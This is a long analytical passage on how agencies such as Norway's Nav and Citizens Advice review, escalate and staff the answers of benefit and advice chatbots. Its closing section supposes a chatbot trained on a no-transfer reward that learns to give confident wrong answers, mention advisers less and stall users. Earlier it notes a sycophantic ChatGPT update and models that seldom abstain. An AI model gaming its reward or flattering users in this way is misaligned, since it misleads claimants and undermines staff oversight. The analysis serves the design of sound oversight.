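Frida's tests checked whether it chose the right topic, but an answer on the right topic may not help the person who asked. Verne, Steinstø and colleagues (2022) examined Frida's logs in *How Can I Help You?* and found irrelevant answers and answers that left out important information. *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services* (2022), a study that Nav funded and two of its employees co-wrote, describes one cause. An adviser explained that Frida did not necessarily have information about whether a question on sickness benefit came from an employer or an employee, which could change the right answer. Even if staff approve the answers for both groups as correct, a user may still get the wrong one.

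The study also describes how staff responded to sudden surges in questions about one topic. The trainers wrote new answers, told the website's editors and recorded messages for callers. Advisers used Frida during live chats because they expected it to have the latest rules. A mistaken edit could therefore also reach the public through staff.

This work became urgent in the pandemic. According to McVey's *Chatboten Frida og utvikling i kanalbruk hos Nav* (2025), Frida received about 120,000 inquiries in 2019 and 881,000 in 2020. In *How the Norwegian government used conversational AI to help citizens*, Boost.ai, which supplies the software, credits a team of six non-technical Nav employees who worked closely with the website's staff and often changed answers several times a day. This suggests that a small team can edit quickly if its members know the rules. But Boost.ai doesn't say how many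 of these edits were wrong, and it describes trainers updating answers themselves, without mentioning a separate approver.

The company also reports that Frida resolved 80% of inquiries. In practice, "resolved" means that the conversation did not pass to a member of staff, which is a poor measure of whether the user got an answer. Farshchian and Parmiggiani (2022) noted in *Does Frida have warm hands?*, a presentation of unfinished research, that users abandoned a large portion of their conversations with Frida.

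Nav's own survey gives a much lower figure for success. McVey, who works at Nav, reports that 32% of the chatbot's surveyed users got an answer to their question in 2021, 34% in 2022 and 38% in 2023, though the 2023 data are incomplete. The figure for the telephone was about 90%. McVey thinks the simplest explanation is that Frida could not discuss a person's own case, and better general answers would not have changed that. The results do not mean that the trainers edited badly.

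People who open Nav's chat still reach the chatbot Frida first, according to Nav's *Contact us*. But staff no longer write all of its answers. In a notice updated in October 2026, Nav states that the chatbot uses approved content from its advisers as well as AI-generated content, and that it labels answers containing AI-generated content. Nav also states that the chatbot does not learn from users' conversations and that they are not used to train or improve the language model. Nav masks personal details in the log, keeps conversations for 90 days, and uses them to check quality and improve the chatbot. Staff can approve every word of the prewritten text in advance, but only the sources, instructions and model that produce the generated answers.

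### Approving a model that nobody can read

An expert at a benefits agency can read a new answer on summer wages in a minute, but she can't read a fine-tuned model that way. She could review the training conversations and reject the bad ones, though a model trained on good examples can still turn out badly. She has to decide mainly from how the model performs in tests.

A model can get a perfect score on such tests and still give many wrong answers after release. Suppose that staff pick 400 questions at random from those that users ask, and the new model answers all of them correctly. A model that gets 0.75% of answers wrong would do this about one time in twenty. At 30,000 answers a day, it would give 225 wrong answers. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. If it leaves out "full-time" one time in ten, staff who ask the question five times will get five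 correct answers 59% of the time.

An approver needs evidence from a wider range of tests for a new model than for a change to a text. Some test questions should cover subjects that were not in the training conversations, because fine-tuning can change those answers too. Experts should also compare answers from the old and new models without knowing which is which. If the training examples and test questions come from the same log, staff must remove the test questions and close copies of them from the training data. Otherwise, the model may score well because it has already seen the answers. Even thorough testing can miss a serious fault. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had done well in its tests but flattered users. The agency therefore has to rely much more on gradual release and quick rollback for a new model than for a text change.

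Neither Nav nor the British team trains its model on users' conversations, so this part of the procedure is hypothetical for both. Training a model makes little sense for a rule that an official can explain in three sentences, because staff can edit the text instead. Fine-tuning may be worthwhile for a more general skill, such as understanding badly spelled questions, where staff can't fix the problem by editing a single page.

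### Too many changes to read

Approval can become a formality when software proposes changes faster than people can check them. If the benefits agency's software proposes 120 changes a week and the expert has ten hours to review them, she can give each one five minutes, but the earnings answer took her two hours. After a few weeks of mostly sensible proposals, she may well start approving them without looking up the rule. Agencies also differ in how much time they set aside for this work. The trainers whom Maragno and colleagues interviewed spent from 10% to nearly all of their working hours on their chatbots.

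One remedy is to group low-risk changes and approve them together. Risk depends on what could go wrong, not on the length of the edit. Deleting the one word "full-time" from the earnings answer has serious consequences, while correcting a misspelled office name on 50 pages is harmless. The approver can read a sample from each group and send the whole group back if she finds a change that affects anyone's rights or duties. But if one change in a group of 50 is bad and she reads ten, she will miss it 80% of the time, so grouping is only suitable when the agency could accept the consequences of the worst change in the group.

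For changes that affect what people must do or what they receive, the agency can cap the number approved each week according to how long a proper check takes. If reviewers have ten hours a week and each check takes two, they can check five changes. The rest have to wait, with fixes for the most harmful faults handled first. Faulty answers stay in use during the wait, so if the queue keeps growing, the agency should find more reviewers instead of shortening the checks. It also needs a faster procedure for emergencies, since Frida's trainers could not have changed answers several times a day if each edit had needed a weekly meeting. A second official could confirm an urgent edit within the hour, and the edit could expire after two days unless an expert had fully checked it.

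The agency should also record every rejection and the reason for it. If an approver accepts 200 proposals in a row, the proposals may all be good, or she may have stopped reading them. Her manager can check by adding a few proposals known to be wrong. Part-time students will probably complain about the earnings answer again next September, and the record will save work by showing staff why the expert rejected "Students do not have to report wages from summer jobs".

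Staff approval of changes does not correct a wrong answer that nobody has proposed to change. It also does not guarantee that a language model will convey the approved text accurately. An expert may approve the correct rule, and the chatbot may later leave out "full-time" when it explains the rule to a part-time student.

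## The case for staff approval of every answer

Some advice services hold that a person should check an answer before anyone relies on it if a mistake could lead someone to lose a benefit or a home. Unlike approval of changes, this check can catch cases where the chatbot leaves out a condition when explaining a correct page.

Requiring staff to approve every answer usually turns the chatbot into a drafting tool for advisers. Few people will wait several minutes in a chat window for each answer. Once a trained person has read the question and checked the rule, the agency may as well have an adviser give the answer. The adviser can also ask for missing facts, such as whether a student studies full-time.

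### How Caddy puts a supervisor between the draft and the adviser

The best-known example is Caddy, which began at a local charity in north-west England. The charity belongs to Citizens Advice, a network that gives free advice on benefits, debt, housing and other problems. The first prototype took about four weeks, according to *Building Caddy*, published by SCVO, a Scottish membership body for charities. The charity then spent roughly a year on a sturdier version, with help from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team that builds AI tools for public services.

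Trainee advisers used to message a supervisor when a client's question was too hard for them. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, demand grew until supervisors could not keep up and clients had to wait. With Caddy, the adviser types the question into the office's usual chat program. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft and can add comments. According to *Introducing Caddy*, the original documentation, the adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it. The adviser then explains it to the client in their own words. If the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments instead.

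Staff approval also helps with immigration advice, which British organisations need accreditation to give. According to SCVO, Citizens Advice reasons that Caddy does not itself give advice, because a supervisor covered by the accreditation validates each response.

Macleod and Austin's *Seeing the System*, a study of Caddy co-written by a member of the charity, lists what a supervisor needs to review answers well: access to the sources and their dates, an understanding of the system's limits, the power to reject or escalate, and a record of what the reviewer saw and did. For the summer wages question, the supervisor would need to see the date of the earnings page as well as its text, since the limit changes every April.

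### What the trial of Caddy measured

i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised trial that compared advisers who had the tool with a control group. Its summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and that the software and supervisor together returned an answer in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and one and a half times as likely to resolve the client's problem. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results come from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, and that the advisers themselves judged whether they could resolve the problem. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices.

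The amount of time Caddy saved is less clear. Stanford Law School says response times fell from ten minutes to four. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a repost of a Sky News report, says the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. A call can hardly last only four minutes if the adviser spends four minutes waiting for an approved answer, so at least one account is probably imprecise about what was measured.

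Stanford Law School treats the 80% figure as the share of answers that were correct, but it is the share that supervisors approved. They may have rejected some accurate drafts for being unclear and approved some that were wrong. None of these accounts mentions a second expert checking the approved answers or gives the rate of wrong advice from advisers without Caddy. If one in 20 approved answers contained a mistake, clients would have received bad advice and the published results would look the same. The advisers' confidence doesn't show that the answers were correct, because an adviser would probably feel just as confident about a wrong answer that a supervisor had approved.

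i.AI's general guidance helps to explain the gap. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) defines quality as accuracy compared with a person doing the same task, and suggests having a supervisor check the output as one way to judge performance. But it also points out that if a person's work counts as the correct answer by definition, no tool can ever do better. For the same reason, a trial that counts approval as correctness cannot detect a supervisor's mistakes. To find them, i.AI could have given a random sample of approved answers to experts who did not know the supervisors' decisions.

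According to Stanford Law School, some drafts failed because Caddy searched only two websites, which did not always cover specialised benefit or debt problems, and because it handled vague questions badly. Citizens Advice considered adding sources and having Caddy ask follow-up questions.

### Letters that the adviser can check from memory

The Money Advice Trust, the charity that runs the British helpline National Debtline, tested a new tool for drafting the letters that confirm its advice to clients after a call. The charity already generates these letters automatically, but they are generic, and it wanted each to reflect the actual conversation. The tool uses the call transcript and the client's record, with model letters and regulatory standards as guidance.

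Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) reports the results of two pilots, each with twenty advisers, who assessed 561 letters in total.

| Advisers' assessment | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| The letter repeated the advice incorrectly | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| Something was missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Something should not have been there | 39.8% | 25.4% |
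| Wording was inaccurate or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| None of these faults | 34.6% | 46.2% |

Between the pilots, the charity and its supplier used the advisers' feedback to refine the tool. Most faults became less common, but the share of letters with something missing did not change. In the second pilot, about 70 letters still misreported the advice. For someone behind on both rent and a credit card, a letter that puts the card debt first could lead to eviction.

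Advisers rated 48.1% of letters fit to send unchanged and 7.3% unsuitable even after a quick edit. The rest needed less than two or three minutes of editing. Advisers rated more letters fit to send unchanged than they found free of faults, so they must have approved at least a few in which they had noted a problem, though the problem may only have been clumsy wording.

Unlike Caddy's supervisors, these advisers had taken the calls and knew what they had told the client, so they could spot a false statement without looking anything up. But an adviser who gave wrong advice on the phone might approve a letter that repeated it.

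The charity has not settled how much checking it will do in regular use. Joseph (2026), the charity's strategy director, writes in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that staff must always review the output. But the presentation of the results leaves open how much human oversight there will be and what standard is good enough. Since the old letters go out automatically, any review would add to the advisers' work, so the charity would get better letters but might not save time.

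### What the software can learn from reviewers

Each review can also help improve later drafts. Suppose the benefits agency's tool writes, "You do not need to report your wages from July and August." The reviewer adds, "if you study full-time and they total less than the limit", and records that the draft left out a condition. The agency can train the model to prefer the corrected version. It can also add the question to its regression test, or add the condition to the search instructions if the software failed to fetch the right passage. The recorded reason matters because a model trained only on the two versions may just learn that longer answers are better.

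The accounts of Caddy do not describe any training on supervisors' decisions. Staff use a dashboard of advisers' questions to see which subjects the advisers find difficult. The clearest test of learning from reviewers comes from a company, Airbnb. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 support staff handled more than 5,000 customer cases with replies drafted by AI models. Staff chose the better of two drafts, decided whether to use it and explained why. They also marked the relevant source documents and noted any that were missing. The company then retrained the models that searched for documents and wrote the drafts. Reviewers judged 88.2% of the retrained system's replies correct, compared with 85.1% before and 86.8% after training on labels that people had made separately from live work. Updates took weeks instead of three months.

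When the researchers trained the model on replies that staff preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred replies that staff had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137. A benefits agency should care more about citing the right sources than about the extra helpfulness, so it would do better to train its chatbot on the answers that staff were willing to send.

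Such labels are usually better than ratings from the public, because the reviewer can compare the draft with the rule. *How do you know if your AI chatbot is actually working?*, by the chatbot supplier Japeto, describes a Brazilian state government's chatbot whose users disliked being told that it had no record of a service. The reply was correct because other levels of government provide those services, so a supervisor would have approved it.

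Reviewers' labels still need checking. Zhao and colleagues used an automated judge to look for poor examples, including labels that contradicted what staff had told the customer, and removed 34.5% of the examples before training the model that wrote replies. Reviewers also tend to accept drafts they should question, and if the agency trains on hurried approvals, the model learns from bad examples.

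### How many reviewers an agency would need

At the invented benefits agency, reviewers would have to check 30,000 answers a day. At one minute each, that takes 500 hours. A reviewer who spends 6.5 hours a day on checks can check 390 answers, so the agency needs about 77 reviewers on duty each day. If the chatbot runs every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, the agency has to employ about 130.

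One minute per answer may be too low an estimate of review time. Zhao and colleagues timed staff as they decided whether to use a draft and explained the decision. The median was 0.95 minutes, but the mean was 3.7 because some cases took far longer. Zhao and colleagues prefer the median as a guide to effort, and some of the longest times may include interruptions. Without the most extreme times, the mean was about 2.1 minutes. But an agency's staffing depends on the mean, because it has to pay for all the time its reviewers spend, including on hard cases.

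| Average time per check | Hours of checking a day | Reviewers on duty | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 500 | 77 | about 130 |
| 2.1 minutes | 1,030 | 159 | about 260 |
| 3.7 minutes | 1,860 | 286 | about 470 |

Airbnb's staff were already dealing with the customer. A reviewer who sees each question without that context might need longer, especially to look up a rule.

An agency with enough reviewers for an average day will still have too few at busy times. Suppose that all its users ask their questions between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. About 50 of the 77 reviewers can then be at their desks at any time, and together they check 3,000 drafts an hour. If 4,500 drafts an hour arrive between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., 3,000 will be waiting at the end of the rush, and a new draft will wait an hour. Over the rest of the day 2,625 arrive each hour, so the queue shrinks by only 375 an hour.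 A student who asks her first question at 1 p.m. and replies at once each time will get her third answer at about 3.40 p.m.

The reviewers could keep up with the midday rush by spending 40 seconds on each draft instead of 60. Waiting times would then look excellent but would not show what the shorter checks had missed. A longer surge is harder to absorb. If a new earnings limit doubled the number of questions for one day, the agency would end the day with 30,000 unchecked drafts, which is a full day's work. Demand can rise much more than that, as it did for Nav's chatbot Frida during the pandemic.

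Queues also form in small offices. If questions arrive at random and the time per check varies widely, a standard formula gives the average wait before a lone supervisor starts a check as *a* / (*s*(*s* − *a*)) hours, where *a* is the number of questions that arrive each hour and *s* is the number the supervisor can check in an hour. A supervisor who averages four minutes per check can do 15 an hour, so the average wait is 16 minutes if 12 questions arrive each hour and 56 minutes if 14 do. Some advisers in the Caddy pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves to avoid waiting for a supervisor.

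### Where full approval is workable

Caddy has since moved in that direction. i.AI's *Building better frontline services* reports that the tool sends responses for human checks "when needed", and that over 40 local offices now use it and more than 70 are waiting for it. Macleod and Austin likewise describe supervisors who review exceptions while advisers authorise the output. The client still speaks to a person, but a second person no longer checks every answer. Citizens Advice has also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without a new review each time.

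Having staff approve every answer is not workable for a public chatbot with thousands of users a day. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that some British government call centres take about 100,000 calls a day, and that the chatbot might handle up to half of routine enquiries. If that meant 50,000 conversations a day with three answers each, spending one minute checking each answer would require about 385 reviewers a day. Citizens Advice, the charity where Caddy began, does not have staff approve every answer from Sparky, its public chatbot for energy questions. Its *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025) describes Sparky as answering general questions at any hour and passing complex ones from vulnerable people to an adviser.

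Full approval suits services where trained staff would have handled the question anyway. Time spent checking a draft then replaces some of the time they would have spent finding the answer. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) describes a three-month experiment with specialists at England's Department for Education who answer questions from regional colleagues. The tool's drafts were most useful when the answer lay somewhere in long guidance on a single subject. They saved no time on simple questions that staff could answer from memory, and the software could not supply judgement or local knowledge. The tool linked each answer to the relevant part of the guidance so specialists could check it without searching.

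Staff approval also suits enquiries that can wait. Airbnb's staff worked in a message channel where customers expected a reply within hours, so a few extra minutes did little harm. Suppose the benefits agency receives 300 written enquiries a day from people who may lose a payment or their home. If reviewers spent ten minutes looking up the rule and correcting each draft, the work would take 50 hours a day, which eight reviewers could cover.

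## The case for handing risky conversations to staff

An agency can have its chatbot answer routine questions alone and pass the rest to staff, instead of having staff approve every answer. The handoffs follow escalation rules, which are written conditions for sending a conversation, or a fault in the system, to a person with more authority. The invented benefits agency's chatbot might tell anyone where to find a form, but hand over a claimant who has missed the deadline for an appeal.

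Suppose the agency hands over one conversation in five, or 2,000 a day. At Norway's welfare agency, Nav, a staff chat took 13 minutes on average in 2024, according to McVey, and an adviser interviewed for *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services* said staff could hold three chats at once. The benefits agency would need about 22 advisers on duty if each always held three chats at once, and 67 if each held one at a time. The higher figure is not far below the 77 reviewers needed to spend a minute on every answer. But the advisers would be solving people's problems, including many that no chatbot can solve, instead of skimming drafts that are mostly correct.

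### What sends a conversation to staff

Seven triggers cover most of the cases in which an agency might want a person to take over.

| Trigger | How software detects it | How detection fails |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a person | A button, or a model that recognises the request | The user doesn't know that staff are available |
| The topic is restricted, such as appeals, deadlines, debt or immigration status | A model sorts each message by topic | "They want it all back by Friday" contains no word for debt |
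| The user seems to be in danger or distress | A list of phrases, and a model that reads the whole conversation | The user hints at it, or another user jokes about it |
| No approved source covers the question | No passage in the knowledge base is close enough in meaning | The search finds a similar page meant for another group |
| Confidence is low | The answer's score falls below a cut-off | The score is high and the answer is wrong |
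| The user keeps rephrasing | Successive messages have nearly the same meaning | The user leaves after the first bad answer |
| Sources conflict | A model compares the passages that the search fetched | The search fetches only one of the two pages |

Users often ask for a person. *Frida forstår ikke mine enkle spørsmål* (Øien, 2022), a master's thesis on Nav's chatbot Frida, cites a September 2021 internal report in which 28.4% of inquiries were requests to talk to a human, more than for any other subject. One user in the logs typed "foreldre" (parents), which Frida did not understand, and then "mennske", a misspelling of the Norwegian for "human". Software that looked for the exact word would have missed this request, a problem that a button for reaching staff avoids if it stays on the screen.

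A list of restricted topics is easy to run because officials can write it in advance and nobody has to estimate a probability. But a topic is only a rough guide to risk. "Where is the appeal form?" is a routine question about a restricted topic, while a wrong answer to a harmless-sounding question about summer wages can cost a part-time student a lot of money. The agency could instead restrict combinations of topic and question type, so that the chatbot may explain how to appeal but not tell a particular person whether they still have time.

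Signs of danger are rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose that five of the agency's 10,000 daily conversations involve someone in real danger, and that the software flags 90% of these and 1% of the others. It will raise about 104 alarms a day, of which four or five are real. If a handoff costs $8, the false alarms cost about $800 a day, which is still worth paying to reach the people in danger. The chatbot should also show an emergency number immediately, because the person may not wait for an adviser.

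Repeated rephrasing is a good sign that the chatbot has failed. Øien describes a user who asked Frida in three different ways whether Nav would tell an employer to send in details of the user's income. Frida kept returning the same general text until the user asked for an adviser. An adviser whom Øien observed received a similar question and thought it was easy. The answer was that the parent has to ask the employer. A rule that offered a transfer after the second attempt would have saved the user some trouble. The transfer should be optional, because rephrasing sometimes works. Another user, who wrote outside opening hours, kept changing the wording until Frida recognised the question, and then gave the chatbot a thumbs up.

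None of the triggers works well when a user doesn't know what to ask. Verne and colleagues point out that people often have a need before they can express it as an answerable question. *Giving help or information?* contrasts a chatbot with a telephone adviser who helped callers make their requests more precise. If a student asks about her summer wages and doesn't mention that she studies part-time, the topic is unrestricted, the source is good and the model's confidence may be high. The chatbot has to ask whether she studies full-time or part-time before it answers, and offer her an adviser if she isn't sure.

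Some agencies let users decide when to contact staff. When the journalist Rognsvåg questioned the Norwegian tax agency's chatbot, it recommended phoning or writing to the agency about anything very important. The advice is sensible but only helps people who suspect that an answer may be incomplete, and the woman who took an eight-hour bus journey after using the same chatbot apparently didn't suspect this.

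### When a transfer is worth its cost

Let *c* be the chance that the chatbot answers a question wrongly, *s* the chance that an adviser does, *H* the harm from a wrong answer and *T* the cost of a transfer. The expected harm is *cH* if the chatbot answers and *sH* if an adviser does, but the transfer also costs the agency *T*. The transfer is therefore worthwhile when (*c* − *s*)*H* > *T*, that is, when *c* > *s* + *T*/*H*.

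Suppose that advisers never make mistakes, a transfer costs $8 and a wrong answer about earnings costs the claimant $400. The chatbot should then hand over any earnings question that it has more than a 2% chance (8/400) of getting wrong. If a wrong answer costs only $2, say because someone opens the wrong form and has to go back, a transfer isn't worth $8 even if the chatbot is certain to be wrong. Advisers do make mistakes, and if they got 5% of earnings questions wrong, the threshold for those questions would rise to 7%.

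An agency can also use the formula to decide which questions a chatbot should answer alone, based on how much harm a mistake would cause. If a chatbot is wrong one time in ten and can't tell which answers are wrong, it should answer alone only when a mistake would cost less than $80. Many questions about benefits involve more money than that.

The cost of a transfer is nearly all staff time. Rognsvåg reports that the language model behind the Norwegian tax agency's chatbot costs an average of 0.46 kroner (a few US cents) per conversation. But *T* should also include what the transfer costs the user. If one user in ten gives up in the queue and loses $50 as a result, that adds $5 to the average cost, and the threshold rises from 2% to 3.25%. An agency with a bad queue would usually do better to fix it than to apply the higher threshold and let its chatbot answer riskier questions.

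The harm is the hardest figure to estimate. Losing $400 can be a nuisance for one claimant and mean a missed rent payment for another, and the chatbot rarely has enough information to distinguish them. For some mistakes, such as wrong advice that leads to deportation, any dollar figure would be arbitrary. The restricted list is a reasonable way to handle such mistakes. It has the same effect as setting *H* so high that almost any chance of error justifies a transfer.

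### Knowing when the chatbot is likely to be wrong

To apply the threshold, the agency needs the chance of error for each question, not just the chatbot's average. Software can estimate that chance from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. It can also ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. All three methods can mislead. Word probabilities partly reflect how many ways there are to phrase a sentence, and a model that reads an out-of-date page may give the same wrong limit every time.

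A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are correct. To check this, experts mark a sample of answers and compare the results with the scores. If only 88 of every 100 answers with a score of 98% are correct, the agency should treat a score of 98% as 88%. It also needs to check important groups separately, since a score that is accurate for claimants as a whole may be much too high for part-time students. This takes a lot of marking, because to be 95% sure that a group's error rate is below 2%, experts would have to mark about 150 answers and find no mistakes.

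The agency needs a score that separates good answers from bad ones, as well as being calibrated. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 90%, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to hand over. The agency can test how well the score separates answers with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of questions that the chatbot answers.

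Suppose experts mark 1,000 answers to questions where a mistake costs $400, and find that 100 are wrong. The agency ranks the answers by confidence and works out what would have happened if the chatbot had given only the highest-confidence answers and advisers had answered the rest correctly at $8 each.

| Answers given by the chatbot | Wrong answers | Error rate | Cost of transfers | Harm | Total |
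|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 800 | 40 | 5% | $1,600 | $16,000 | $17,600 |
| 600 | 12 | 2% | $3,200 | $4,800 | $8,000 |
| 400 | 4 | 1% | $4,800 | $1,600 | $6,400 |
| 0 | 0 | n/a | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |

The 2% threshold applies to each question, not to the average. Going from 400 chatbot answers to 600 adds 200 answers with eight mistakes, an error rate of 4%, so the chatbot should hand those 200 questions to staff. At 600 answers, the average error rate is 2% and the total cost is the same as if staff had answered everything. Of the options in the table, 400 answers has the lowest total cost.

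GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, with 90% accuracy. These figures alone don't show how much more accurate it would be if it answered fewer questions.

Language models tend to answer when they should decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this partly to tests that award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose setting a confidence target *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With a target of 98%, which matches the 2% threshold, a mistake would lose 49 points.

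*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should not have answered outright, including some that lacked a necessary fact. Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Those models are now old, but Majithia and colleagues reported in 2026 that models seldom declined questions about British government services. An agency should therefore not rely on telling the chatbot to "hand over if you are unsure". Separate software that calculates the score and transfers the conversation to staff is safer.

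### Whom Frida passed to staff

More has been published about Nav's handoffs than about those of most agencies. *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services*, a study of Nav's advisers, reports that about one in five of Frida's inquiries went to staff over a year. Users can reach a staff chat only through Frida, and McVey's figures show a similar share for 2021, with 233,000 staff chats for a million Frida conversations, or 23%. By 2024 the share had risen to 34%, with 208,000 staff chats for 617,000 Frida conversations.

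The increase may reflect a change in who used Frida rather than a decline in how well it worked. In June 2022 Nav removed the chatbot's icon from most of its website, so people then found it mainly on the front page and the contact page. Someone who opens a contact page is more likely to want a person than someone who clicks an icon out of curiosity.

Frida seems to have transferred conversations to staff more because users asked than because the conversations were risky. Advisers told Øien that most of the conversations they received came from people who had asked for a human almost at once. Some had questions about their own cases, which Frida could not see. Others had already received a correct answer and wanted a person to confirm it, and one adviser could have pasted Frida's text back into the chat. Øien regards many of these transfers as unnecessary, since they lengthen the queue. But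 the users could not know that Frida was right, and if an answer affects a month's income, checking it may be worth a few minutes of an adviser's time.

In Nav's survey, 83% to 85% of people who chatted with an adviser in 2021–2023 said they got an answer, more than twice the share for Frida. This is partly because advisers can look up a person's case. None of this research measures how much Frida's wrong answers harmed people who never reached an adviser, so it cannot show whether Nav handed the right fifth of conversations to staff.

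Research on other Norwegian chatbots suggests that many conversations fail without a transfer. *User Interactions With a Municipality Chatbot* (2023) analysed 2,663 dialogues from six municipalities. The researchers judged 68% of the chatbot's responses relevant, and found that 66% of the dialogues offered help that the user probably used. If the benefits agency had the same results and handed over the remaining 34% of conversations, staff would receive 3,400 a day. Brief, practical messages were more likely to get relevant responses. People with complicated problems often need longer messages to explain them, so an agency might offer an adviser earlier to users who write long messages.

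### Handoffs that fail

A transfer works only when an adviser is available. Nav's advisers chat from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays, which is 18% of the week, while Frida answers at any hour. Outside those hours, Frida told people who asked for a human that the chat was closed and invited them to ask the chatbot instead. This defeats the purpose of the rule when a question is risky, so the chatbot should still withhold the answer, take a message and say when an adviser will reply. Nav has a written service that could handle these messages, and its average reply time in 2024 was 1.5 working days.

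The Canada Revenue Agency's rules are clearer but leave more people out. According to the agency's *CRA's online chat services*, users start with a generative chatbot and can ask for a live agent if it doesn't help. Agents are available from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays, but only to people who have signed in to their accounts. Someone who starts on the public website has to sign in and ask the question again, and someone who has lost access to their account may have to register again first.

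The Canada Revenue Agency's agents can't help with some topics, including capital gains, rental income and the taxes of people who have died. Those questions go to the telephone lines. The agency publishes the list, so users can check it before they join a queue. At Nav, Øien watched an adviser receive a question about financial support from someone who had waited for some time. The adviser told the person to phone or contact a local office, because municipalities handle that kind of support. The chatbot could have explained this before the wait.

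Context can also get lost. Nav's advisers began by asking users for a minute to read their conversation with Frida, and one adviser told the researchers that a summary would be quicker. The Canadian chatbot now gives agents a summary. But a summary can repeat the chatbot's mistake. If a student wrote that she studies part-time and the summary is only "student asking about summer wages", the adviser may give her the same wrong answer as the chatbot did. The adviser should see the summary beside the user's own words, with the reason for the transfer.

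Many users give up before any of this happens. In Øien's survey, one person abandoned Frida and phoned, and another contacted Nav through Facebook. Others may not try again. McVey found that staff chats immediately fell by about 6,500 a month when Nav hid Frida's icon, probably because people could no longer find the way to an adviser. Telephone calls and written questions did not rise significantly. Use of the website's search engine rose by about 70,000 a month, so some people may have found their answers there, but the data can't show how many.

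Users also learn how to get past the chatbot. One told Farshchian and Parmiggiani that the conversation becomes "all about fooling the chatbot to let me talk to a human being". If the benefits agency sends anyone who mentions an appeal to an adviser, people with other problems will soon start to mention appeals. This lengthens the queue for people who really are appealing, and it makes the log less reliable as a record of what people need. Users have less reason to trick the chatbot if they can openly ask for a person, even if they have to wait.

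### Faults that staff must escalate

Handing a conversation to an adviser helps one person. If the chatbot has told her that part-time students need not report their wages, it is probably telling others the same thing. Stopping this requires a different kind of escalation rule, one that sends the fault to someone inside the agency with the power to act on it.

Advisers are well placed to notice such faults because they see the chatbot's answers in the conversations they take over. They need a quick way to report a fault, such as a button that attaches the conversation and opens a field for describing what was wrong. Ackerman and colleagues similarly recommend that a chatbot quickly pass conversations on subjects it wasn't built to handle to staff, and that the agency collect data from the staff to update the chatbot and its tests.

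The agency should decide in advance how serious each kind of fault is, so that an adviser doesn't have to argue about it during a shift. The benefits agency might use four levels.

| Level | Example | Who must know | Time limit for action | Who may switch off the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The chatbot reveals personal data or gives dangerous advice to someone in distress | The duty manager at once, and the head of service within 15 minutes | 30 minutes | Any adviser on duty |
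| Serious | A wrong answer about money, a deadline or a duty to report | The duty manager and a subject expert within an hour | 4 hours | The duty manager |
| Moderate | A confusing answer that is unlikely to cost anyone money | The content team by the next working day | 5 working days | The service manager |
| Minor | A misspelled office name | The content team, in a weekly list | The next regular update | Nobody needs to |

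The time limits greatly reduce the number of people exposed to a fault. If the 200 daily conversations about earnings arrive evenly over ten hours, 80 more people will ask about the rule in the four hours allowed for a serious fault. If the report waited a week for a meeting, 1,400 would. Each time limit has to start when the first member of staff learns of the fault, or a manager could meet every limit by opening reports late. The chatbot also runs at night, so the agency needs either to have someone on call or to keep the chatbot off risky topics until morning.

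When staff switch off a topic, the chatbot stops composing answers about it and instead shows users the official page and offers them an adviser. Switching off a topic by mistake causes some inconvenience, but hesitating may let a harmful answer continue. The agency should therefore let many people switch a topic off, but require a subject expert's approval to switch it back on. It must also plan for the extra work. If all 200 people with questions about earnings each day asked for an adviser, their 13-minute chats would add up to 43 hours of chat a day.

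Levels can be wrong too. One complaint about a confusing answer looks moderate, but if three advisers report the same answer in a day, the agency should treat the fault as serious until an expert has reviewed it.

### How training can discourage transfers

An agency that pays for every handoff will want fewer of them. Ackerman and colleagues count a prompt transfer to a person as a successful outcome, but they also recommend measuring the share of "contained" calls, which the chatbot completes without staff. Frida's supplier counted "resolved" inquiries in much the same way. Such a figure is useful for describing staff workload, but it becomes dangerous if the agency trains the chatbot to increase it.

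Suppose the benefits agency fine-tunes its model with a reward of one point for each conversation that ends without a transfer. A part-time student asks whether she must report her wages. The chatbot gets nothing for handing her to an adviser, but it gets a point if it confidently tells her she has nothing to report and she leaves satisfied, or if it keeps asking her to rephrase the question until she gives up. Over many conversations, training makes the behaviour that earns points more common, so the model may come to sound more certain, mention advisers less often and ask more needless questions. The agency's figures will improve as this happens, even if nobody intends it.

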